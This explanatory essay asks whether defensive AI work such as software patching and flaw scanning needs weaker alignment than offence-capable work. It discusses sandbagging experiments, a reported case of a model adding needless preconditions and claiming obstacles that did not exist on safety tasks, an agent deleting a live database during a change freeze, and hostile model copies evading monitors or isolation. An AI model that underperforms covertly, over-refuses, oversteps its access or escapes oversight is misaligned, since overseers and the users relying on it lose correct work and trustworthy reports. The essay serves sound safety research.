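# Whether defensive jobs for early transformative AI need weaker alignment than offence-capable work

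## The claim and what it would mean for a job to need less alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its overseers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to achieve in early transformative AI, meaning the first AI systems able to change the world's economic or strategic situation on a large scale. Some people who expect such systems soon would first use them for protective work, such as repairing software, detecting attacks and preparing for epidemics. They often also hope that protective work requires less alignment, so that people could trust an AI system with it sooner than with work that could do harm directly.

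Whether a job is defensive or offensive does not settle how risky it is. A hospital might ask an AI system to find vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone break a system's rules) in the software that runs its wards, and to write patches that remove them. Researchers elsewhere might ask the same system to write exploits, which are working methods of using such flaws, on a computer in a sealed laboratory with no network connection. The hospital job may be the riskier one, even though most people would probably say that the laboratory job needs more trust because an exploit is a kind of weapon and a patch is a repair. The hospital job lets the system change software that patients depend on, and a patch that quietly opens a new hole can look much like a good one. A bad output in the laboratory sits on a machine that the researchers can wipe. It becomes dangerous if someone carries the exploit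 out of the building or the isolation fails.

A job's alignment requirement is how strong, and how well evidenced, a system's alignment must be before it is reasonable to give the system that job. Let p be the chance that the system works against its overseers' intentions in the job, H the harm this would do despite any checks, and B the gain from giving the job to this system instead of leaving it to someone else or undone. Roughly, handing over the job makes sense only if p × H is smaller than B, so p must be below B/H. With a gain worth $1 million and a possible harm of $100 million, overseers could accept a chance of up to 1 in 100. If the harm could reach $10 billion, they could accept only 1 in 10,000, and they would need far more evidence to be confident that the chance was that low.

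A job can therefore tolerate a less trustworthy system either because H is small or because B is large. An emergency raises B, which may justify gambling on a system that nobody trusts, but it doesn't make the gamble safer. It can also raise the value of offence-capable work (tasks that exercise or produce the ability to attack, whatever their purpose) as much as it raises the value of defensive work.

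### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim, which might be called the purpose version, is that a job's defensive aim by itself lowers the alignment it needs. The features version is that the aim itself makes no difference, but defensive jobs usually have features that lower the requirement: the harm from a bad action is limited, people can check the output, and the system needs only narrow access. The no-difference version is that defensive jobs as a class need just as much alignment as offensive ones.

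Nobody seems to defend the purpose version in print. The closest is a remark by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Wiblin suggested that asking an AI to solve alignment may be the worst use of the technology, because the AI might be undermining the people it claims to help. He found it much easier to picture AI helping with other dangers, for example with countermeasures to new destructive technologies. Cotra disagreed, replying that a misaligned AI that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon would have the same incentive to do biodefence badly as to do alignment research badly. Wiblin then explained that he meant people who think alignment is fairly easy and so already trust the AI. Read that way, his remark doesn't support the purpose version, because people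 who are satisfied that a system is aligned aren't asking it to pass a lower bar. Cotra's reply also bears on p, because a defensive purpose gives a hostile system a reason to fail.

The features version has more supporters, though they seldom put it in terms of defence. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes limiting a system's capabilities along several dimensions at once, so that it is capable enough for the work people want but too weak in other areas to become a powerful optimiser that nobody can interrupt. The proposal is about how to build the system rather than whether its job is defensive, but it also assumes that limits can replace some of the trust. Cotra is fairly hopeful about control techniques, a related approach that aims to get useful work out of a system that may be misaligned. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak describes a similar plan to build an AI that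 is expert at AI research, a narrower task than general intelligence, and have it solve alignment before anyone deploys something broader. He thinks this will not solve the problem.

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* comes close to the no-difference version. It argues that an AI able to defend indefinitely against an existential threat from misaligned AI needs, broadly, all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. This claim is about capability, and it bears on alignment only if we add that a defender with an attacker's abilities could do the same damage, so people would need comparable assurance about its motives. That added step can fail if people confine the defender. The essay describes its thesis as poorly argued and possibly too strong, and it allows an exception for general countermeasures, such as mathematically verified software, that rule out whole categories of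 attack without anyone having to search for each one.

### Defensive acceleration

Much of the enthusiasm for protective AI work goes under the name d/acc, a term from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expands the term to decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up the technologies that protect people relative to those that harm them. He has in mind physical, biological, cyber and information defence, and his examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and early detection of viruses in wastewater. He also wants these technologies to avoid giving more power to a central authority, because he thinks the centre is often a source of risk.

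Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge, so he proposes building things that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. His proposal is closer to the features version of the claim, although it sounds like the purpose version. Once engineers have tested an air filter, its safety does not depend on the character of whoever designed it, so if an AI system designed the filter, people would need to trust that system less. If an AI system instead monitors a city for attackers and decides whom to stop, people are relying directly on its judgment, however protective its purpose.

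Buterin draws a similar line in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI systems win the trust of governments and companies and then kill most of humanity. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes him as preferring defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could subvert a top-down defence and use it to attack. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario, shares the preference but doubts that such defences are always available. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since dressing everyone in body armour would not be feasible. He also thinks that safety depends on the most powerful AIs being aligned, whatever protective tools exist. Abram Demski makes a more damaging point in the same discussion. In the scenario, AI systems would develop the defensive technologies, and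 the best of those systems would be working together, so they could fail to produce the defences that mattered or produce poor ones.

Under Cotra's proposal, AI systems would do most of the defensive work. Once AI begins to automate AI research, she would redirect as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protection. The AI systems would work on alignment, find and patch flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers found them, develop medical countermeasures, and help people reason and negotiate. She thinks there might be only six to eighteen months to do this. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, which was recorded in October 2025, no AI company had committed to redirecting any particular fraction of its AI labour.

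The alignment requirement matters here because the window is short. Cotra assumes that at the start nobody will know whether these systems are aligned. Checking everything the systems produce slows the work, but if people stop checking, they may give the systems the power to take over. A class of jobs that was both useful and safe to delegate early would ease that choice, so the features version deserves a close look even from people who reject the purpose version.

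### The minimality principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, compares plans in a way that gives little weight to their labels. In *Minimality principle* (2017), he assumes that, when people build the first sufficiently advanced AI, each small addition to its power brings additional danger. He concludes that the AI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing later AIs from destroying the world about six months afterwards. He judges a plan's danger by the cognition it requires from the AI, so the least dangerous plan may not be the one with the fewest actions that look risky in the ordinary sense.

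His example is a system that searches every possible domain for strategies to achieve an end. If that kind of search is dangerous, designers should confine routine work to searches within one domain. Wider searches should be rare and visible to the programmers. The system should need permission to begin one, and its operators should validate the results before it continues.

The principle can reverse the usual verdict on the two opening jobs. The defensive instruction "Keep this hospital safe from every attacker, by whatever means work" could lead the system to reason about staff, suppliers, rival AI systems and the limits on its own access. A system may be able to follow the offensive instruction "Write an exploit for this known flaw in this program" by thinking about one program. If the hospital gave a narrower order, such as to repair one named flaw, the defensive job would regain its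 advantage because it would no longer require such broad thought.

However, Yudkowsky gives no measure of dangerous cognition, and an overseer who sees only a finished patch cannot tell how widely the system searched. The principle also covers little of what happens to an output afterwards, and an exploit produced by narrow, harmless reasoning can still shut down a hospital if it leaks.

The principle compares only plans that would avert the catastrophe, so being harmless is not enough to recommend a task. The entry *relevant limited AI* shows how hard that condition is to meet. Its example is a boxed AI that may only output formal proofs of given theorems. A simple verifier checks each proof, reports a 1 or a 0, and throws the proof away. People could trust the answers if nobody could hack the verifier, but no one has explained how knowing which theorems are provable would save the world.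 A critical reply beneath the entry argues that safe systems should also be nearly as effective as unsafe ones, because if a safe AI were ten times as expensive, it would take very good coordination to keep people from using the cheaper system. The same concern applies to heavily supervised defensive work, because supervision takes money and time.

### High impact tasks

Sammy Martin's *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) describes how much defensive work would have to accomplish in terms of "high impact tasks", which are powerful tasks that significantly change the strategic situation around AI and reduce the overall risk. Martin allows for many such tasks, each removing part of the danger, whereas older alignment writers often discussed a "pivotal act", a single decisive action by a single system. His examples include securing a computer system against any attacker quickly and cheaply,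 developing vaccines that spread from person to person, and building self-replicating nanotechnology. He also counts parts of alignment research, such as automated tests for deceptive goals.

Martin argues that the difficulty of alignment depends on the task. He asks how complex the training feedback must be for a given AI design to perform a given task as its overseers want. Human ratings might be enough for some tasks, while others might need feedback based on the system's internal workings. This fits well with the idea that some jobs need less alignment than others. On this account, defending the features version means showing that cyber defence needs only relatively simple feedback.

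He then observes that opinions tend to fall into two camps. One thinks fairly simple feedback will do and that tasks like automated cybersecurity would reduce the risk enough. The other thinks the feedback must be very complex and that the necessary tasks are far harder, on the order of nanotechnology. Martin thinks this is because people who expect alignment to be difficult also worry more about other developers deploying misaligned systems, and so believe it would take something more powerful to change the situation.

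If Martin is right, people who think cyber defence would be enough also tend to think alignment is manageable, so they have the least need for jobs that require little of it, while the people who most need such jobs tend to think them too weak. But this correlation rests on Martin's reading of the debate, and he grants that it is inexact. People who believe that patching the world's software will not end the danger can also still want it patched. On Martin's own account, high-impact tasks can reduce risk incrementally, so a job can be worth doing early even if it is not sufficient.

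### Five properties for comparing jobs

Whether a particular job can tolerate a less trustworthy system depends largely on five properties, none of which follows from calling the job defensive.

- Reach is how many systems or people one action, or one shared fault, can affect before someone stops it. A patch for one hospital has a small reach. The same patch has a large one if it installs itself overnight in every hospital that uses the software.
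- Reversibility is how far people can undo the harm once they notice it. A backup can restore a damaged database, but it cannot undo a wrong dose, and nobody can recall an exploit that has leaked. Paul Christiano's "low-stakes setting", in which no small number of decisions matters much and retraining can correct errors, depends heavily on this property.
- Checkability is whether someone can establish that the work is correct, at acceptable cost and without trusting whoever produced it. The laboratory can run an exploit and see whether it works. The hospital cannot so easily confirm a report that its software has no flaws left.
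- Exposure to hostile input is how much of what the system reads could come from someone trying to mislead it. A program that screens a hospital's email reads attackers' messages every day, while a sealed laboratory can choose everything its system sees. Good alignment is only a partial answer here, because a system that is trying to do what its overseers intend can still be fooled.
- Reliance is the extent to which people have dropped or weakened other protections because the AI defender is there. If the hospital keeps its security staff and its paper records, a failure by the AI leaves it roughly where it was before. If it has dismissed the staff and thrown away the paper, the same failure could close the wards.

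## When the harm from any one bad action is bounded

One argument for the features version relies on small reach and easy reversal. If no single action in a job can do much damage, and people can repair the damage quickly, then H is small whatever the system's motives are. This is the bounded-downside argument:

1. Each action in a protective job changes little, so one bad action does limited harm.
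2. Overseers notice when an action was bad.
3. They can undo the harm, or retrain the system, before many bad actions add up.
4. The total harm therefore stays tolerable even if the system sometimes acts badly, and the job needs only a system that behaves well on average.

Suppose an AI system suggests patches to a hospital's engineers, who test each one on a spare machine before installing it. A bad suggestion wastes an afternoon, or takes the booking system down for an hour until the engineers roll back the patch. They then add the bad suggestion to the examples for the next round of training. Even a system with hostile aims would achieve little with any one suggestion, as long as the engineers recognise the bad ones.

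### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, formalized this reasoning in 2021. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making sure a system sticks to it in rare and dangerous situations. He wasn't writing about defensive jobs. His formal definition of a low-stakes setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much, has five parts.

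- The system receives a series of inputs x[1], x[2], and so on up to x[T], and produces an output y[t] for each. T is the number of decisions.
- U[t](y) is the utility people can expect if the system produces output y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a limit on how much U[t] can differ between any two outputs, and so on what one decision can cost.
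- k is the retraining delay. Overseers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k.
- The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. The O means "up to some constant factor".

The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The square root of T matters most for the argument, because it makes the permitted average loss per decision shrink towards zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. If the system makes a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted total loss grows only tenfold.

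Good average behaviour is enough here because overseers can wait for unfamiliar inputs to arrive instead of predicting how the system will handle them. The system may respond badly to a new kind of attack until the overseers collect examples and retrain it, but those mistakes do little harm. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, contrast this with high-stakes work, where developers have to prevent the worst failures because one could be catastrophic. They propose searching in advance for inputs that make a model fail and training on those. Developers can skip that search in a low-stakes setting. They also have less to fear from a system that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to cause harm, since no single decision would let it cause much.

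The proof adds up each decision's loss. U[t] assumes aligned behaviour at all later steps, so each loss excludes any later misbehaviour, and the losses sum to the total shortfall. Standard results on learning from a stream of decisions show that gradient descent, the usual way of improving a model in small steps, keeps this sum within the required limit when the losses are convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

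Christiano accepts that the proof fails for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. He argues heuristically that something similar still holds. Where training cannot find the best model, he expects that to hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that anyone with a satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The bound is therefore a reasonable expectation for the systems people would actually deploy, but it has not been proved for them.

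It also assumes a perfect training objective. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and gets a bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of cases the system still gets wrong after training has achieved its objective, for example because the human judges share a bias. The ρε′T term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so further experience doesn't remove it.

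### A worked example

In this example, the constant factor is 1 and utility is measured in dollars. The hospital's engineers review patch suggestions one at a time, a bad patch costs at most $500, and feedback on each patch reaches the system ten patches later. So ρ is $500 and k is 10. For comparison, the last column uses a ρ of $50 million, the cost of losing the hospital's whole network.

| Patches (T) | Permitted total loss, ρ = $500 | Average per patch, ρ = $500 | Average per patch, ρ = $50 million |
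|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $500 | $50 million |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 | $5 million |
| 1,000,000 | $5 million | $5 | $500,000 |

The first row doesn't reassure the engineers, because a hundred patches at $500 each could never cost more than $50,000 anyway. The bound is lower than this limit only when T is greater than k². With a delay of 1,000 patches instead of ten, the hospital would need more than a million decisions before the bound became useful, so the argument can fail when retraining is slow, even if each mistake is cheap.

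After 10,000 patches, the average permitted loss is $50 per patch. If the reviewers' shared blind spots leave 2% of patches wrong, that adds an average of $10 per patch, however many patches are made. A hospital that gains $200 from a typical patch would still gain much more than it lost, without having shown that the system would behave well in every situation.

Suppose the system installs patches on every machine by itself, so that one bad patch could destroy the network. The mathematics still holds, but the hospital has only one network and would need 100 trillion patches to bring the average permitted loss down to $50.

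Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that aiming for a low average loss "implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible". They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every decision, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each one. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding it across 10,000 decisions.

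Their remedy is to let the learner ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The result is better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in very similar ones. The learner can then ask only about unfamiliar inputs, and over time it does almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves that such a learner can also earn high rewards, even where some harm is irreversible.

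This could help with defensive jobs whose stakes are not low, but its assumptions fit security work poorly. One assumption is that what is safe in one case is probably safe in a similar case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the example of spots on an X-ray. If a 3 mm spot is safe to ignore, an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot probably is too. In software, however, changing one character can turn a harmless command into one that wipes a disk. The learner must also follow its rule for asking for help, and overseers can't assume it will if they suspect the system is misaligned.

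### Copies that make the same decision

The formula treats decisions as separate events that happen one after another. Suppose a company installs the same model on a million hospital computers, and a bad decision on any one of them costs $500. If every copy responds to the same malformed file in the same way before anyone can react, the copies have in effect made a single decision, and ρ is $500 million. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a simultaneous failure of this kind, in which a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers without any AI misbehaving.

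Running many copies also lengthens the delay. Because k counts decisions, not days, a million copies that each act once before the next round of training raise k to about a million, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Hostile copies might also be able to coordinate without communicating. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that separate runs could do so simply because the same underlying system produces them all. For instance, each copy might independently choose the same public event as the moment to act.

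One response is to use different models in different places, but buyers may have little reason to do so, because the same product can be the best choice for each of them. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the same result as showing that when institutions share one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

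Different language models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. In another set of results, from 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong. So were more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Exam questions are very different from security decisions, and newer models may behave differently, but the pattern gives some reason to doubt that better models will fail more independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language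 Models* (2026) concludes that auditors should measure how models fail together, because counting providers can overstate the models' diversity.

The same problem weakens arrangements in which one AI checks another. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the chance that a flaw escapes both as

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b is the chance that the builder creates a flaw in a given case, t is the chance that the checker misses it, E is the average over cases, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. If each fails in one case in ten, and the failures are unrelated, one flaw in a hundred cases gets through. If both fail in exactly the same cases, the covariance is 0.09 and one case in ten gets through, as if nobody had checked at all.

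Ghanem calls it a hypothesis that models which build, defend and test software will fail together in this way, since nobody has yet measured all three roles at once. The nearest evidence he cites comes from two preprints on AI-written programs. In one, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five models gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models therefore lowers the effective ρ, but by less than it would if their failures were independent.

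### Harm that retraining cannot fix

Retraining changes the system's future behaviour but does not repair the damage it has already done. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though the company had declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered its data from a snapshot kept by the platform. Without the snapshot, the data would have been lost permanently, so Ghanem concludes that reversibility mattered more than the instruction the agent had received.

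Harm can also build up through many small steps. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He thinks AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what the systems were doing, because conditions could get worse through a thousand changes that nobody could interpret. The formula covers this case through ε′. If reviewers cannot recognise a harmful step, their feedback will not correct it. With a 2% error rate and a cost of $500 per error, a million decisions would cause $10 million in losses.

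Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect such errors in alignment research, which is a protective job. Training a system to win reviewers' approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment research an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone found the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to sabotage anything, so evidence of good intentions would not be enough to make the job safe.

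*low vs high stakes alignment*, an informal set of research notes, raises the question of whether a disaster with a hundred preconditions, none of them harmful in itself, counts as low-stakes. Under Christiano's definition, it seems clearly high-stakes. The first 99 steps barely reduce U[t], because U[t] is calculated on the assumption that an aligned system takes over afterwards and does not take the hundredth. Nearly all the loss therefore comes at the last step, which makes ρ the size of the disaster. In practice, people could easily misjudge this. If a system asks for a hundred firewall exceptions that together open a path to the hospital's backups, an engineer who estimates ρ from the first 99 will get a figure close to zero.

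### Sealed offence and live defence

In Christiano's setting, the argument depends on how much harm an action can do and whether people can correct it in time, not on what the work is for. It therefore applies to defensive and offence-capable work alike, but only when the work meets the setting's conditions.

Buhl and colleagues describe a setting they think could plausibly be low-stakes. An AI agent does research for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They check the paper repeatedly before using it, since the agent could still do harm by reporting false results, hiding malicious code in what it sends out, or escaping. To judge the stakes, they would compare the number of bad actions needed for serious sabotage with the number the agent is likely to take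 in one run. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and one in 200 is bad, it would take about ten bad actions. If sabotage needed fifty, a run would probably be safe, unless the agent interfered with the reset so that bad actions built up across runs.

Their agent does AI research, but engineers could use the same arrangement for writing exploits. ρ is small as long as the exploits stay inside and the isolation holds. Taking an exploit out to use it is a separate decision with a much larger ρ. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the low-stakes assumption will hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, which might defeat the isolation. They are more hopeful about early systems under careful conditions.

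Live defence can fail the conditions even when the system is much weaker. During an attack, a defender may have seconds to decide which of the hospital's computers to cut off. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person authorise in advance a set of actions the machine may take quickly, all of them reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine might limit login attempts or quarantine a computer, but any action outside the set would wait for approval or be unavailable.

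This brings part of live defence back within the argument, though people have to judge reversibility by what each machine does. Reconnecting an office computer undoes nearly all the harm of disconnecting it, but reconnecting a patient monitor does not undo the harm if staff missed an alarm in the meantime. Restricting what the defender may do also does not reduce the harm from inaction. A system that can only raise an alarm still has a large ρ if the hospital could lose its network because the system stayed silent during a single attack.

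Finally, Christiano's setting requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. The sealed exploit writer can do neither unless it breaks out. A live defender with authority over the hospital's servers may also control the logs engineers would need to detect its misbehaviour and the backups they would need to undo the damage.

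## When a defender fails to act and people rely on it

Even if the hospital took away an AI defender's control of servers, logs and backups and let it only give advice, the hospital would still be exposed to failures of omission. These are harms that happen because a defender didn't find, report or stop something it could have.

Suppose the AI scans the hospital's software and sends the engineers a list of 200 real flaws, but leaves out one that lets an outsider into the pharmacy system. Every action in the logs was helpful, so the engineers have nothing to undo. They can't easily confirm that the list is complete, so they don't know about the omission, and can't retrain the AI on it, until an attacker uses the flaw.

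### Inability, carelessness and sandbagging

The scanner might have been unable to recognise the flaw. It might have been careless, for instance by stopping early when a longer search would have found it. Or it might have found the flaw and kept quiet, which researchers call sandbagging: deliberate underperformance. (Strictly, a scanner that could not have found the flaw has not failed by omission, but the hospital is just as exposed.)

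All three produce the same clean report, but they differ in how well the scanner's record predicts what it will miss. An incapable or careless scanner tends to miss flaws that are subtle or buried in long files, so its past results are a fair guide to future misses. A sandbagging scanner can report thousands of minor flaws correctly and withhold the one that matters. A more capable model should miss fewer flaws by accident, but any deliberate misses may be harder to notice.

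Psychologists have a test for telling inability from pretence. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who cannot answer forced-choice questions will guess and score near chance, while someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with two options each, a guesser gets about 50 right, so a score of 30 would be very suspicious. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. The test also suits security scanning poorly, because a scanner that misses a flaw reports nothing, so there is no chance level to fall below.

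### Experiments on deliberate underperformance

Much of the early evidence shows only that models can underperform when someone gives them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review, points out that the study that coined the term instructed the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. In another study, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. The researchers had not asked for wrong answers in this study, although they had supplied both the goal and the threat.

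In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that models from several companies took "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Special training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, but models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the true improvement could be smaller.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost exactly the hospital's problem. The researchers collected 500 short pieces of code, each containing one known flaw. Half the flaws were of types that a small, weak model usually found, and half were of types it usually missed. In the final test, a stronger model found 98% of the easy flaws and 71% of the hard ones. After the researchers trained it to withhold the hard ones, it reported about 93% of the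 easy flaws and none of the hard ones. Its hidden reasoning still named the hard flaws about as often as before the training. Ten rounds of questioning by the weak model did not get it to report any of them.

The researchers deliberately built in this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. The scanner also acted according to the type of flaw, so it didn't have to judge what a particular overseer was likely to miss. Anyone who could read its reasoning would have caught it, though Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to reason without writing down as much.

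Testers have done poorly at spotting such models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest run with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, underperforming on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The opposing team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

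The same study's results on undoing sandbagging were more encouraging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to unlock than one with a password. The study also used only one team of testers and tests with clear right answers.

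The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues in which the supervisors were weaker than the model. The model gave plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. When training only rewarded answers that a weak supervisor approved of, it almost always failed, because the model learned to write more convincing wrong answers. Training the model to imitate the weak supervisor's own answers before rewarding it recovered between 88% and 99% of its full performance. Finke's scanner also stopped sandbagging after a little more imitation training. Overseers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging that they can't reliably detect, provided they can retrain the model, which a hospital that rents a scanner over the internet usually can't do.

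### Underperformance that nobody requested

Some evidence from outside staged experiments concerns GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. When it launched in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The publication Transformer quoted this statement and also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like.

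In November, OpenAI published an investigation into GPT-6 Astra. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, staff had noticed in August that Astra added needless preconditions to safety research, dropped approaches that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model. To measure the problem, OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation in the same code, so that a task looked like either safety research or research on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

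The gap shrank from 6 points to 5 when OpenAI left out open refusals, and to 0.75 when it left out every run in which Astra's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as a strategy. OpenAI thinks the most likely cause is excessive caution, but it cannot rule out motives that never appeared in the reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions its researchers first noticed. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

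This is weak evidence of hostile sandbagging, but it should still worry anyone planning to use AI for defence. A good report on a serious flaw looks much like an attacker's notes, so an overcautious system might hold back the finding the hospital most needs. In one case IT之家 describes, Astra narrowed its analysis during exploit research without clearly telling the user why.

### How reliance raises the cost of silence

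The cost of a silent failure depends on the hospital's reliance on the AI. The figures in this example are illustrative. With its old defences, a hospital has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year. With a working AI defender, the chance is 2%. If the hospital cuts its old defences and the AI then silently fails, the chance is 40%. Let q be the chance that the AI silently fails, for whatever reason. If the hospital has cut its old defences,

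yearly risk = 0.02(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.02 + 0.38q

This reaches 10% when q is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. Above that, the hospital would be safer without the AI. If it keeps its old defences, and they work as well as they used to, a silent AI only returns it to the original 10%:

yearly risk = 0.02(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.02 + 0.08q

| Chance that the AI silently fails | Yearly risk, old defences cut | Yearly risk, old defences kept |
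|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 21% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 21% | 6% |
| 100% | 40% | 10% |

The 21% threshold is too high if the silence is deliberate. The 40% figure is for attackers who only sometimes come across the gap. If the AI goes silent exactly when an attack comes, or tells the attackers where to look, a breach is nearly certain and the threshold falls to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%.

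Averages also hide the risk that every copy fails at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals cut their old defences and each use a copy of the same AI, which has a 10% chance of failing silently. They would average 58 breaches a year, down from 100. If the copies fail independently, most years will be close to that average. If they all fail together, nine years in ten will have about 20 breaches and the other will have about 400.

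A year with 400 breaches could be far more than ten times as bad as one with 40, because hospitals could not send patients to their neighbours and there would be too few specialists to restore their systems. If harm grows with the square of the number of breaches, it comes to 100² = 10,000 units a year under the old defences and averages 0.9 × 20² + 0.1 × 400² = 16,360 under the shared AI. On that assumption, the AI becomes worse than the old defences once its chance of failure exceeds about 6%. Each hospital could reasonably buy the AI to reduce its own risk of a breach, even though the country as a whole would become less safe.

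### Whether people do cut back

Most hospitals would keep their old defences when the AI arrived. But staff attention is also a defence, and it can decline without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers call this automation complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as monitoring an automated system less than one should, with failures as a result. Both experts and novices do this, and more so with very reliable systems. In one experiment, people noticed more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but they still noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand.

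*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure and trust the systems too much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is less than about 70–75% reliable. The finding closest to the hospital's case is in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which reports that clinicians may accept a machine's advice and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal, which is similar to a security report listing no threats.

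Someone who checks a dependable aid less often may be using their time well. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to its likely value and the effort of getting it. However, a long run of good results from Finke's scanner would justify checking it less, even though it never reported a hard flaw. These studies also concern individuals' attention, so they don't establish how often organisations go further and dismiss staff or let backups lapse.

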